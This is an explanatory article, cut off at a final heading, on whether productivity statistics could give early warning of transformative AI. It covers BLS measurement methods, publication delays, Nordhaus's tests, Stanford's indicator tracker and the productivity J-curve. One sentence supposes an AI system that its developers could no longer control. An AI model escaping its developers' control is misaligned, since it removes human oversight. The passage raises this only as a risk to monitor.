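# Can productivity statistics serve as an early warning of transformative AI?

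## What the statistics measure and what an early warning requires

Productivity statistics are official estimates of how much an economy produces relative to the work and equipment it uses. Governments publish them alongside gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces for final use. Central banks and finance ministries use them to forecast growth and tax revenue. Some economists now watch them for signs of transformative AI, meaning artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time.

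That definition follows the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a web page where economists track twelve indicators of such a change. Their main example is an economy in which a shortage of workers no longer limits output because machines do the work and also multiply and improve themselves. The title goes back to the economist William Nordhaus, who asked in 2021 whether computing was about to push growth past a point after which it would rise rapidly, and concluded that the point was not near.

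AI has since advanced faster than most people expected. A government that wants to prepare for a transformation needs to know whether its productivity statistics would show one in time, which depends partly on how statisticians construct them.

### Four statistics in a small economy

The table describes an imaginary economy that sells only bread and repairs. The upper rows show what a statistician could observe over two years, and the last four rows show what the statistician would calculate.

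| | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaves sold, at $1.00 in both years | 60,000 | 63,000 | +5% |
| Repairs sold, at $10.00 and then $10.50 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| GDP in current dollars | $100,000 | $105,000 | +5% |
| Hours worked | 4,000 | 4,040 | +1% |
| Capital (ovens, tools), year one = 100 | 100 | 103 | +3% |
| Hourly pay | $15.00 | $15.45 | +3% |
| Real GDP, in year-one dollars | $100,000 | $103,000 | +3% |
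| Labor productivity | $25.00 | $25.50 | +2% |
| Total factor productivity, year one = 100 | 100 | 101.2 | +1.2% |
| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | −0.6 point |

Spending rose 5 percent, but some of that rise is only the higher price of repairs. Real GDP removes price changes. Statisticians take the growth in the quantity of each good and average the growth rates, giving each good a weight equal to its share of spending:

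real GDP growth ≈ sum over all goods of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

Bread accounts for 60 percent of spending and its quantity grew 5 percent, while repairs did not grow at all, so real GDP grew 3 percent. A good on which people spend little therefore adds little to real GDP growth, however fast its quantity grows. The other 2 percent of growth in current-dollar GDP is inflation, as measured by a price index called the deflator, which is current-dollar GDP divided by real GDP.

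The remaining formulas come from the methods handbook of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*, the unit that produces the American productivity figures. Labor productivity is the simplest of them:

labor productivity = real output ÷ hours worked

Output rose 3 percent and hours 1 percent, which leaves about 2 percent more output per hour. Part of that gain has an obvious source, since each worker now has more equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP) takes the equipment into account by dividing real output by labor and capital combined. In growth rates:

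TFP growth ≈ output growth − (labor's share of costs × labor growth + capital's share of costs × capital growth)

In the bread economy, the combined inputs grew by 0.6 × 1 plus 0.4 × 3, or 1.8 percent, and TFP grew by the remaining 1.2 percent. The extra equipment accounts for the other 0.8 points of the productivity gain. In practice, statisticians also weight hours by workers' age and education, because replacing beginners with veterans gives an economy more labor even if total hours stay the same. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), American labor productivity grew 2.2 percent in 2025. TFP contributed 0.8 points, capital 0.9 and the changing make-up of the workforce 0.4, with a small gap from rounding.

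A firm that installs AI servers and earns only an ordinary return on them raises output per hour without raising total factor productivity (TFP), because the servers count as capital input. TFP rises when output grows by more than the measured inputs can explain. Because it is a residual, it also picks up any error in measuring those inputs. Capital input in particular depends on assumptions about how long machines last and what they would cost to rent.

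The labor share is the part of income that goes to people for their work:

labor share = labor compensation ÷ output, both in current dollars

Bakers and repairers earned $60,000 of the $100,000 in year one and about $62,400 of the $105,000 in year two. Their hourly pay rose 3 percent while productivity and prices each rose 2, so pay fell about 1 percent behind the value of what an hour of work produced. The same arithmetic explains a good deal in real data. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) for the second quarter, hourly pay in American business rose at an annual rate of 2.7 percent, productivity at 1.4 percent and the price of business output at 7.0 percent. The labor share fell to 52.9 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947, and most of that quarter's fall came from prices. (The level itself is partly an estimate, because nobody can observe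 how much of a shop owner's income is pay and how much is profit.)

### How the American figure comes about

The US productivity figure that newspapers report is output per hour in the nonfarm business sector, and two agencies share the work of producing it. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles GDP, supplies the output data. It starts with GDP and subtracts the output of farms, general government, nonprofit institutions and households, including the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves. The remainder was about 76 percent of GDP in 2025. An AI system that transformed public administration, or the many American hospitals and universities that are nonprofits, would therefore barely change the headline figure.

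The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates the hours, starting from a monthly survey in which employers report jobs and paid hours. It subtracts vacation and other paid leave, adds the unpaid overtime of salaried staff, and uses a household survey to add the self-employed and people who work unpaid in a family business. It then divides output by hours to get productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, output rose 1.7 percent and hours rose 0.3 percent, which gives the 1.4 percent productivity growth above.

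Those are annual rates, meaning the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a full year, or (1 + quarterly growth)⁴ − 1. Actual growth in output per hour during that quarter was about a third of one percent. Annualizing magnifies noise as well as growth, so a single release can support different headlines. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) used the annualized figure from the November 5 release. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* used the smaller gain over four quarters.

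The first estimate of a quarter's productivity appears within 40 days of the end of the quarter, about a week after the first estimate of GDP. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics handbook, a revision follows about 30 days later, and another about 60 days after that, together with the first estimate for the next quarter. For the first quarter of 2026, the bureau first estimated productivity growth at 0.8 percent. It cut the figure to 0.3 percent in June, as Quartz (2026) reported, when the BEA lowered its estimate of output, and raised it back to 0.8 percent in August when the output estimate went back up.

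Annual updates reach further back. Each November the Bureau of Labor Statistics incorporates the BEA's revised output for the previous five years, and each March it incorporates corrected hours, after the employer survey is checked against a near-complete count of jobs. In March 2026 it lowered hours for six consecutive quarters without changing output, which raised estimated productivity growth in 2024 and 2025.

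Government shutdowns can also delay the data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Schedule of Releases and Revisions for Productivity Program* had set November 6, 2025 for the first estimate of that year's third quarter, but a 43-day shutdown delayed it until January 8, 2026, as The Productivity Institute noted.

TFP takes much longer, because statisticians have to estimate the capital stock first. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes it once a year. The 2025 figures appeared on March 19, 2026, eleven weeks after the year ended, and were provisional because the capital estimate for the latest year uses six broad types of asset, compared with ninety for earlier years. The bureau's *Revised total factor productivity 2024* (2025) raised the estimate of 2024 TFP growth in private business from 1.3 to 1.5 percent, nine months after the first estimate. The breakdown by industry, which would help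 show whether the gains came from industries that use AI, takes longer still. The bureau published the 2025 breakdown on November 20, 2026, in its *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release*.

If American productivity growth had jumped on January 1, 2025, the first labor productivity figure to include the jump would have been due on May 8, four months later. TFP figures would have taken more than fourteen months, and the industry detail almost twenty-three. Deciding whether the figures marked a new trend would have taken longer still.

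### Three events a warning might concern

People who ask for an early warning of transformative AI can have different events in mind, and a statistic that helps warn of one event may be useless for another.

One event that an early warning might be for is faster growth itself, which productivity growth records more than it predicts. The economist Chad Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a policy organization in Washington, put American labor productivity growth at about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s, 2.2 percent since mid-2022, and nearly 3 percent in the boom of 1995 to 2004. Moving permanently from 1.5 to 2.2 percent would make GDP per person 7 percent higher after a decade than it would otherwise be, which is a large gain but far short of an Industrial Revolution.

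Another event is a large loss of work or wages, to which productivity is indirectly related. If firms need fewer hours for each unit of output, their costs and prices tend to fall, customers buy more, and some of the lost work comes back, in the same industry or in others. Syverson points out that earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which spread across the whole economy and prompted further inventions, added 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade or two, and that the economy absorbed the displaced workers easily. Adding 5 to 10 points for a few years, which no economy has yet experienced, might displace more workers than the economy could absorb.

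The productivity figure alone cannot distinguish between these two events. Output per hour in the bread economy would rise 11 percent if it sold the same goods with 10 percent fewer hours, or if everybody kept working and output grew 11 percent. Telling the two apart requires looking at output and hours separately. Wages need their own series as well, because they don't always rise with productivity. Over the year to the second quarter of 2026, American productivity rose 2.2 percent, while hourly pay after inflation fell 0.1 percent.

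The remaining event is the arrival of AI capabilities that are dangerous or hard to reverse, such as a system that could help someone build a weapon or one that its developers could no longer control. Such a system might exist inside a laboratory before it earned any revenue. GDP would include the money spent on building it but would not measure the danger.

### Four tests

A statistic works as an early warning of any of these events if it moves before the event, rarely raises false alarms, lets people trace the movement to AI, and leaves time to act.

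Economists call a measure that moves before the thing it predicts a leading indicator. Growth in GDP or productivity cannot be a leading indicator of an acceleration in growth, because the two are the same thing. If the acceleration came in stages, however, a modest early one might still warn of a much larger one. The Stanford economists openly chose direct measures of economic impact over what they call "more leading, speculative indicators", reasoning that a real transformation should ultimately show up in the direct measures.

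Because transformations are rare, even an accurate signal can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a takeoff has a 2 percent chance of beginning in any given year, and a signal catches every takeoff but also goes off in 5 percent of ordinary years. In a thousand years, it would go off correctly 20 times and falsely 49 times. Watching many indicators at once makes false alarms more likely. On the Stanford page, an indicator counts as "strong evidence" when it passes the 95th percentile of what chance would produce around its 2010 level, so each one has a 5 percent chance of passing even if nothing has changed. With twelve independent indicators, the chance that at least one passes is 46 percent. The actual twelve overlap, which changes the exact figure, but a single strong reading is still weak grounds for alarm.

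Neither productivity measure was designed to show how much of a change AI caused. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes movements in output per hour to the joint effect of technology, investment, capacity use, the organization of production, managerial skill and workforce effort, among other things. TFP removes the contribution of measured capital and labor but still combines new technology with economies of scale and the movement of resources between firms. A government that saw productivity surge would need other evidence before it could attribute the surge to AI, and the right response to an AI surge may differ greatly from the right response to a recovery in demand.

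Whether a warning leaves time to act is a matter of subtraction:

usable time = lead over the event − publication delay − time needed to recognize the change

An indicator's usable warning time is its lead over the change it predicts, minus the publication delay and the time needed to tell the signal from noise. This has to exceed the time a government needs to respond. If an indicator moves six months before the change, is published two months later and then takes a year to tell apart from noise, the warning comes eight months after the change. The same indicator might still be useful if the change were slow enough, so whether it can serve as an early warning depends partly on how quickly one thinks AI could transform an economy.

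Five views of how the statistics would behave lead to different answers. Some economists expect a real transformation to push growth, productivity and capital's share of income far enough from their past behavior to show up in the aggregates. Others expect official statistics to understate productivity growth while firms train people and reorganize around AI, then overstate it some years later. Some national accounting specialists think the accounts miss much of what AI produces, or spread it across industries in a way that keeps anyone from adding it up. Several growth theorists argue that measured growth could stay ordinary even if AI took over most tasks, because spending would shift toward whatever remained scarce. Some researchers who study AI risks expect the decisive changes in what AI systems can do and who controls them to come before the growth.

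## The view that a transformation would show in the aggregates

Explosive growth is growth in output, so it has to appear in GDP. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an online essay based on US tables of what each industry buys from the others, estimates that a fully automated economy could double in about a year. At that rate, output would grow about 19 percent in a quarter. American business output grew about 0.4 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and no ordinary revision or recovery from a recession could explain a gap that large.

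Growth theory supports the same expectation. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, start from two regularities of industrial economies: output per person grows at a fairly steady rate, and labor's share of income stays fairly constant. Both depend on machines needing people. Extra machines are worth little without workers to run them, so growth cannot outrun improvements in what each worker can do. If machines could do everything that workers do, output in the simplest case would be:

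output = A × machines + B × workers

Here A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, and B is what one worker produces. Output compounds even if A stays constant, because machines build more machines, and the share of it that workers produce shrinks toward zero. If A keeps rising, the growth rate does too. A scarce resource such as land would slow this growth but not stop it. With land earning 5 percent of income, full automation would raise capital's share from 33 to 95 percent and multiply the long-run growth rate more than tenfold.

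The prediction about labor's share is a little less secure than the one about growth. Trammell and Korinek describe what they regard as an edge case, in which machines reproduce without human help but consumer goods still need workers, who keep a fixed share of income while output soars. Even in that case, the transformation would be visible in output.

If explosive growth has to show up in the statistics, then finding no sign of it there is evidence that it has not begun. Suppose someone thought there was a 10 percent chance that it had begun, and a 5 percent chance that the statistics would miss it if it had. After seeing no sign of it, that person should lower the estimate to about half a percent. It is harder to judge how much this evidence tells us about the next ten years, which depends on how gradually the change would arrive.

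### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a full draft of the 2021 article, proposed six tests of whether such growth was approaching and applied them to American data. The tests grew out of a puzzle, which was why the economy had not sped up even though the cost of a standard computation had fallen by an average of 53 percent a year from 1940 to 2014. Nordhaus's answer was that people cannot eat electronic output, and that production also needs labor, energy and materials. The effect of computing on growth therefore depends on how easily it can replace other goods and inputs.

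Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how readily firms replace labor with computing as computing gets cheaper. If computing becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to labor and the elasticity is 1, firms use about 10 percent more computing relative to labor, and the split of their spending stays the same. If the elasticity is 1.25, they use about 12.5 percent more, and spending shifts toward computing. If it is below 1, computing's share of costs shrinks as it gets cheaper, and it eventually contributes little to growth.

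An elasticity above 1 leads to runaway growth in Nordhaus's model. Computing takes over more of production, so more of the economy improves at the pace of computers. The extra output pays for more computers, and growth speeds up again. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed workforce, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital whose efficiency improved 10 percent a year. Growth became explosive after about 70 years. Wages also rose sharply, although labor's share of income fell toward zero. Nordhaus defined the singularity as growth above 20 percent a year, which the simulated economy reached when capital's share of income passed 80 percent.

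Most of the tests look for one link in that chain:

| What Nordhaus looked for | What the American data showed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above 1 | 1.08 for 1948–2014, or 0.66 if the calculation allows for technology that steadily favors one of the two | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0 percent a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
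| A rising capital share of income | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Capital fell slowly relative to output between 1960 and 2012 | Negative |
| A rising share of information capital in all capital | Intellectual property, including software and research, went from 2.8 percent of private assets in 1960 to 6.4 percent in 2012, but information equipment slipped from 4.5 percent in 1990 to 3.7 percent | Positive |
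| Hidden productivity growth that the statistics miss | No broad surge in industries that use computers | Negative |

Economists can test for hidden productivity growth in information technology by looking at the industries that buy it. If statisticians underestimate how much the computers that airlines buy have improved, airlines will seem to do far more with much the same equipment, and the missed improvement will be counted as TFP growth in air travel. Businesses bought 77 percent of American information technology in 2002, so most such errors should appear in the TFP of the industries that use it. But Nordhaus found rapid TFP growth only among the makers of computers and electronics, at about 8 percent a year from 1987 to 2014.

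The argument does not cover consumer purchases of these products, which were about 2.5 percent of GDP. Nordhaus took 10 percentage points a year as the largest plausible error in the products' productivity growth, which would make overall productivity growth look 0.25 points too low. (The draft prints 0.025, apparently a misplaced decimal point.) An error of that size could not hide explosive growth, but it could hide part of an early acceleration, since it is about a third of the increase in American labor productivity growth between the 2010s and the period since mid-2022.

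Even the two positive tests implied a distant date. At the pace since 2000, capital's share would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would take more than a century to dominate the capital stock. Newer data barely change the first date. Labor's share was a record-low 52.9 percent in the second quarter of 2026, which leaves 47.1 percent for everything else. At Nordhaus's rate of increase, that remainder would still take about 70 years to reach 80 percent.

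These dates are reliable only if the future resembles the recent past. In the simulated economy, technology improves at the same rate forever and the elasticity never changes, so signs of trouble appear decades ahead. Nordhaus could therefore write that a world in which labor earns almost nothing "is far off and will flash warning signals", and the 2021 article presents the tests as an early warning. One participant in a forum discussion of the article, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, objected that the tests use a little short-term data and an opinionated model of technological change.

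Trammell and Korinek describe an economy that would transform with much less warning. Robots can already do all human work, but they cost too much, so firms build none. Wages rise with ordinary growth until robots become cheaper than workers. Growth and the labor share look completely normal until that point, when growth begins to accelerate and the labor share begins to fall. A sudden drop in the price of robots would make this happen sooner. They conclude that rapid growth will probably arrive eventually "whether or not economic data suggest that it is imminent".

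If productivity statistics showed no acceleration in 2026, economists could infer a good deal about 2040 in an economy like Nordhaus's simulation, but very little in the one with expensive robots. Even after an acceleration began, it might be slow because, as the economists Jones and Tonetti argue, the tasks that people still perform limit the gains from automating the others.

### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

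The Stanford Digital Economy Lab launched its AI Economic Indicators on June 10, 2026. They include the twelve indicators of economic transformation, which the Lab calls the Transformation Tracker. Trammell works on the tracker with Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist who directs the Lab, and Connacher Murphy, a research manager there.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab kept three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. It dropped the elasticity of substitution because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret. It also dropped hidden productivity growth, which is by definition missing from the accounts, because nobody regularly publishes figures for it. The lab hopes to add an estimate later from its own GDP-B project.

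It has a more fundamental reason for dropping the ratio of capital to output, which is of little use as a test if nobody knows whether a rise or a fall would signal a transformation. Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise as information capital accumulated. The Stanford economists think it might rise for a while but would eventually fall, as each unit of capital produced more and more.

The Lab also added interest rates, although they have a similar problem. It counts a rise in real interest rates as evidence of transformation, partly because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. In Nordhaus's draft, real interest rates fall to zero as capital becomes abundant. An economist who expected that would count a fall as evidence of transformation.

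The Lab also added output growth, labor productivity growth, two measures of energy and two network-adjusted capital shares. A network-adjusted capital share is the part of each dollar spent on a product that goes to capital, counting every supplier. For example, a factory without workers might sell a machine for $100, spend $60 on parts and keep $40 as income from its equipment. Capital earns all the income inside the factory. But if the parts supplier pays half of its $60 in wages and buys nothing from anyone else, capital receives $40 at the factory and $30 at the supplier. The network-adjusted share is then 70 percent, because the factory still depends on the supplier's workers.

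A share of 100 percent would mean that the product needed no paid human labor anywhere in its supply chain. If machines that make machines reached that point, they could multiply without being limited by the number of workers, as in Trammell and Korinek's equation. The tracker therefore follows the share for electronics manufacturing and the highest share in any industry. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests applying the same measure to AI research, to see how far the research could sustain itself without people.

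The Lab then works out whether each indicator is unusually high:

1. It arranges every series so that a higher value points toward transformation. Shares cannot go below 0 or above 100 percent, so it converts them to logits, log(share ÷ (1 − share)), which have no limits.
2. It fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, typically starting in 1997. The formula is value = a + b × time + deviation, and each deviation can depend on earlier ones, because a high year often follows another high year.
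3. It uses the fitted formula to generate an artificial history, then fits the formula again to that history. Many repetitions show how far luck could have distorted the estimated trend.
4. It simulates the years after 2019 from each refitted formula, but centers the simulations on the trend's 2010 level instead of extending the trend.
5. It compares a one-year average of the real data with one-year averages from the simulations. A reading at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory evidence. Between the 20th and 80th percentiles the evidence is neutral, from the 80th up to the 95th it is mild, and at the 95th or above it is strong.

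The choice of 2010 as the center strongly affects the result. An indicator that climbs half a point every year and rarely strays more than 2 points from its trend would stand 8 points above its 2010 level by 2026. Under this method, that would be strong evidence of transformation, even though the indicator behaved the same way before 2019. The Lab chose this center deliberately, so that a lasting trend would count as evidence and an indicator that had been falling would count only after it recovered.

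These were the results on July 1, 2026:

| Indicator | Evidence | What the Lab observed |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| TFP growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labor productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | High, but not decisively outside its past range |
| Capital share of income | Strong | Old upward trend continues |
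| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
| Highest network-adjusted capital share | Neutral | Flat, and below its peak earlier this century |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back to levels of the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and R&D | Mild | Recovered since the pandemic and rising |
| Software and R&D as a share of business assets | Strong | Old upward trend continues |
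| Energy consumption growth | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| Electricity generation growth | Mild | Slightly above its historical average |

Six indicators were neutral, four gave mild evidence of a transformation and two gave strong evidence. None contradicted one. The Lab concluded that the evidence was not decisive. It describes the results as monthly, but on August 24 the page still showed the July 1 figures.

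### How much six out of twelve is worth

If all twelve indicators had stayed around their 2010 levels, each would have had a 20 percent chance of passing the 80th percentile, and on average 2.4 would have passed, but six did. If the indicators are independent, the chance of six or more passing would then be about 2 percent, which looks like fairly good evidence that something has changed.

But the indicators overlap. Three of the six that passed describe the makeup of the capital stock, and a surge in software spending alone would raise two of them. Overlap leaves the average number of passes at 2.4 but makes extreme counts more common. In an exaggerated case, where the twelve indicators formed four groups of three that always passed or failed together, there would be an 18 percent chance that at least two groups, and therefore six or more indicators, would pass.

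Old trends weaken the comparison further. Both indicators with strong evidence have kept rising as they did before 2019, so they differ from their 2010 levels but show no recent break. If both are excluded, four of the remaining ten pass, and the chance of four or more passing is 12 percent even if all ten are independent. Excluding them is a little harsh, because a transformation could also keep an old trend going. Information equipment has only returned to the share it had in the early 2000s, and no transformation followed then.

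The indicators that moved could show much the same readings in an investment boom that ended in disappointment as at the start of a transformation. Buying servers and software changes the make-up of the capital stock immediately, and data centers use electricity whether or not their AI earns anything. The three indicators of growth in output or productivity, on which this view mainly rests, are all neutral. Both network-adjusted capital shares are also neutral, which suggests that production has not become noticeably less dependent on human labor.

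The neutral result for labor productivity also gives an idea of how large a change has to be to register on the tracker, because the pickup since mid-2022 was too small to do so. The Lab's comparison period usually starts in 1997, in the middle of an earlier and stronger boom, so the recent increase probably looks unremarkable next to it.

An economy that doubled every year would leave no such doubt, but it would already be 26 percent larger by the time the first GDP estimate for the first quarter of that growth appeared, a month after the quarter ended. The Stanford economists accepted this kind of delay by choosing direct measures. The aggregates can serve as a warning only if the acceleration starts slowly enough.

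Suppose annual growth starts at 2 percent and doubles every three years. It reaches 4 percent after three years and 20 percent after about ten, so a government that recognized the first doubling within two years would still have about five years left. If growth doubled every six months instead, it would reach 20 percent in about 20 months. That would leave 14 months after the first doubling, and for the first 12 of them the tracker's one-year average would still include slower growth from before the doubling.

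## The view that productivity is understated first and overstated later

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Spreadsheets and databases were spreading through workplaces, yet TFP was growing more slowly than it had in decades. Economists call this the Solow paradox. Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, reviewed the usual explanations. One was that computers were still too small a part of the capital stock to affect overall productivity much. Another, which became more popular after productivity picked up in the 1990s, was that firms had to reorganize before computers could help them much.

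The economic historian Paul David had found the same delay with electricity. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a long steel shaft connected to the machines by belts. Owners had to place the machines around the shaft, in buildings strong enough to hold it, and run the engine even when they needed only one machine. Electric motors reached factories in the 1880s, but according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, they supplied less than 5 percent of mechanical power in American factories in 1900. Many owners who switched put motors where the steam engine had been, kept the shafts and saved little.

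The large gains came when each machine got its own motor. Engineers could then arrange machines in the order of production, in lighter single-story buildings, and stop one department without stopping the whole plant. Devine (1983) calculated that electric motors made up about 78 percent of the capacity for driving machinery by 1929. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that total factor productivity (TFP), or output relative to labor and capital, had grown less than 1 percent a year in American manufacturing for about three decades. From 1919 to 1929 it grew more than 5 percent a year, and growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

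Electricity was not the only cause. The United States had ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages relative to prices were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. David and Wright think that expensive labor and the new factories reinforced each other. They also explain that owners waited so long because the old plants still worked and utility power became much cheaper only during the First World War.

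Most of the delay was therefore real. Factories that still ran on steam gained nothing from electric motors, so statisticians were right to record no gain. *Why Is Productivity Growth Slow?* (Syverson, 2018) lists slow implementation and mismeasurement as separate explanations for weak productivity growth despite promising technology. The productivity J-curve connects the two, because reorganizing takes time and also produces something valuable that the national accounts leave out.

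### How uncounted investment distorts the figures

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) starts from intangible capital, meaning lasting productive assets without physical form. The US national accounts already treat software and research as investment, but they generally leave out the staff training and redesigned ways of working that make the software useful. In an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson compares employees who redesign their company with employees who construct an office building. Accountants would count the building as output but the redesign only as a wage cost.

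Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of output a year, and its equipment never changes. In years two and three, ten employees stop making products and redesign the firm's work around AI. Their redesign work is worth $1 million a year. Each year's work comes into use the following year, adds 20 percent of its value to output every year and never wears out.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
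|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees making products | 100 | 90 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Employees redesigning work | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Redesign in use | 0 | 0 | $1.0m | $2.0m | $2.0m |
| Recorded output | $10.0m | $9.0m | $9.2m | $10.4m | $10.4m |
| Recorded output plus redesign work | $10.0m | $10.0m | $10.2m | $10.4m | $10.4m |
| Measured productivity growth | | −10.0% | +2.2% | +13.0% | 0% |
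| True labor productivity growth | | 0% | +2.0% | +2.0% | 0% |
| True TFP growth | | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In year two the firm appears 10 percent less productive, although its employees create as much value as before. In year four measured productivity jumps 13 percent, while true output per employee rises 2 percent. Most of the jump comes from ten people returning to work that statisticians count. True TFP never changes, because the whole lasting gain is a return on the $2 million that the firm invested in itself.

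Labor productivity, the headline figure, becomes accurate again sooner than TFP does. By year four the firm actually produces 4 percent more per employee than in year one, and its recorded labor productivity is correct. Its recorded TFP stays 4 percent too high, because statisticians attribute output from uncounted capital to the firm's efficiency.

For a whole economy, the formula that Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive for the error comes to:

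measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = *i* × (measured TFP growth − growth of hidden investment) + *c* × growth of hidden capital

Here *i* is hidden investment as a share of all output, counted and uncounted, and *c* is the share of all output that hidden capital earns. The part with *i* is the effect of missing output, and it is negative when hidden investment grows faster than measured TFP, as it usually would while firms are adopting a new technology. The part with *c* is the effect of a missing input, and it is positive as long as the stock of hidden capital is growing.

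Suppose measured TFP grows 1 percent a year throughout. Early on, hidden investment is 3 percent of output and grows 20 percent a year, while hidden capital earns 2 percent of output and grows 10 percent a year. The error in measured growth is 0.03 × (1 − 20) + 0.02 × 10, or about −0.4 points, so true growth is about 1.4 percent. Years later, hidden investment is 4 percent of output and grows only 2 percent a year, while hidden capital earns 8 percent of output and grows 6 percent a year. The error is 0.04 × (1 − 2) + 0.08 × 6, or about +0.4 points, so true growth is about 0.6 percent. True growth has fallen by more than half, while measured growth has not changed.

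The error in measured productivity growth first falls below zero and then rises above it, roughly tracing a J when plotted over time. Measured growth can be positive, or even rising, and still be too low.

The formula is hard to use directly, because nobody observes what hidden capital earns. Statisticians often treat everything that labor does not receive as the income of visible capital, which mixes the two kinds of capital together. Brynjolfsson and colleagues get around this by assuming that hidden capital grows as fast as visible capital:

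true TFP growth = (1 − *i*) × measured TFP growth + *i* × (growth of hidden investment − growth of capital)

If hidden investment is 5 percent of all output and grows 15 percent a year, while capital grows 3 percent, measured productivity growth of 1 percent corresponds to true growth of 1.55 percent. One way to estimate hidden investment is to assume that it moves in step with visible investment of the same kind, so that every dollar spent on software, for example, comes with a certain amount of training and redesign. The only unknown is then the size of that amount.

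### Inferring hidden capital from share prices

Investors who buy a company pay for everything that makes it profitable, including assets that appear on no balance sheet. If a company's visible assets would cost $100 million to replace and the market values it at $180 million, the other $80 million may be hidden capital. Across many companies, a regression can estimate how much market value accompanies each dollar of a given visible asset:

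market value = constant + *a* × total assets + *b* × accumulated R&D + error

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated versions of this equation from about 268,000 annual observations of listed American companies between 1962 and 2017. The market valued a dollar of ordinary assets at almost exactly a dollar, but a dollar of accumulated R&D at between $1.51 and $2.84, depending on the other variables in the equation. A value of $2 would mean each dollar of R&D came with about a dollar of hidden capital.

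They had no comparable company data for computers and software, so they assumed that each visible dollar came with $9 of hidden capital, for a total value of $10. They based this on earlier work, mainly a 2002 study by Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang. That study estimated the total at about $12 with a standard error of $4, so its data were compatible with values from about $4 to $20.

| Visible investment | Market value per visible dollar | Adjusted TFP compared with the official level |
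|---|---|---|
| R&D | Estimated separately for each year | 1.6% lower at the end of 2017 |
| Computer hardware | $10, assumed | 3.2% higher at the end of 2016 |
| Software | $10, assumed | 12.4% higher at the start of 2017 |
| Combined | | 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 |

(In the abstract of the published article, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) attribute the 15.9 percent to hardware and software alone.)

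The R&D result shows that a large amount of hidden capital doesn't necessarily cause a large error. Companies have invested in research at a fairly steady rate for decades, so the missing output and the missing input roughly cancel. Software investment has usually grown much faster than other investment, and the missing output has outweighed the missing input.

The 15.9 percent depends heavily on the assumed $10. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also show results for $5, $3 and $2. At $2, each dollar of software would come with $1 of hidden capital instead of $9, which would shrink the software gap roughly in proportion, to perhaps 1.5 percent. The error would be in the same direction, but few people would worry about one that small.

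Their adjusted growth rates cast some doubt on the second half of the J:

| Average annual TFP growth | Official | Adjusted | Official figure too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | 1.63% | 2.20% | 0.57 points |
| 2005–2017 | 0.40% | 0.71% | 0.31 points |

By these estimates, official productivity figures were too low during the boom of 1995 to 2004, even though the boom looks like the payoff from computers, when the figures would be expected to be too high. They were too low because firms were adding hidden capital faster than they were profiting from it. Hardware did produce some overstatement once investment in it slowed, about 0.3 points a year at the end of the period. Software had not yet reached that stage in 2017, more than 20 years after its J-curve began. A surge in measured productivity therefore does not prove that the understatement has ended.

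Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated how much hidden investment in AI it would take to explain the slowdown in American GDP growth, which averaged 2.72 percent a year from 2000 to 2007 and 2.17 percent from 2010 to 2017. The answer was an average of about $107 billion a year. Visible corporate investment in AI was $26 billion to $39 billion in 2016, so each visible dollar would have needed $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment. They considered hidden investment on that scale plausible for 2017, given the estimates for computers, but not for earlier years, when companies spent far less on AI. The calculation does not show that the hidden investment took place.

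AI investment has since become much larger, but it is hard to say how much hidden capital comes with it. Filling a cloud company's data center with servers may require less change in how people work, per dollar, than putting a computer on every desk, which changed how millions of people worked. That may hold only until the cloud company's customers reorganize around what the servers do.

### Monopoly profits and optimistic investors

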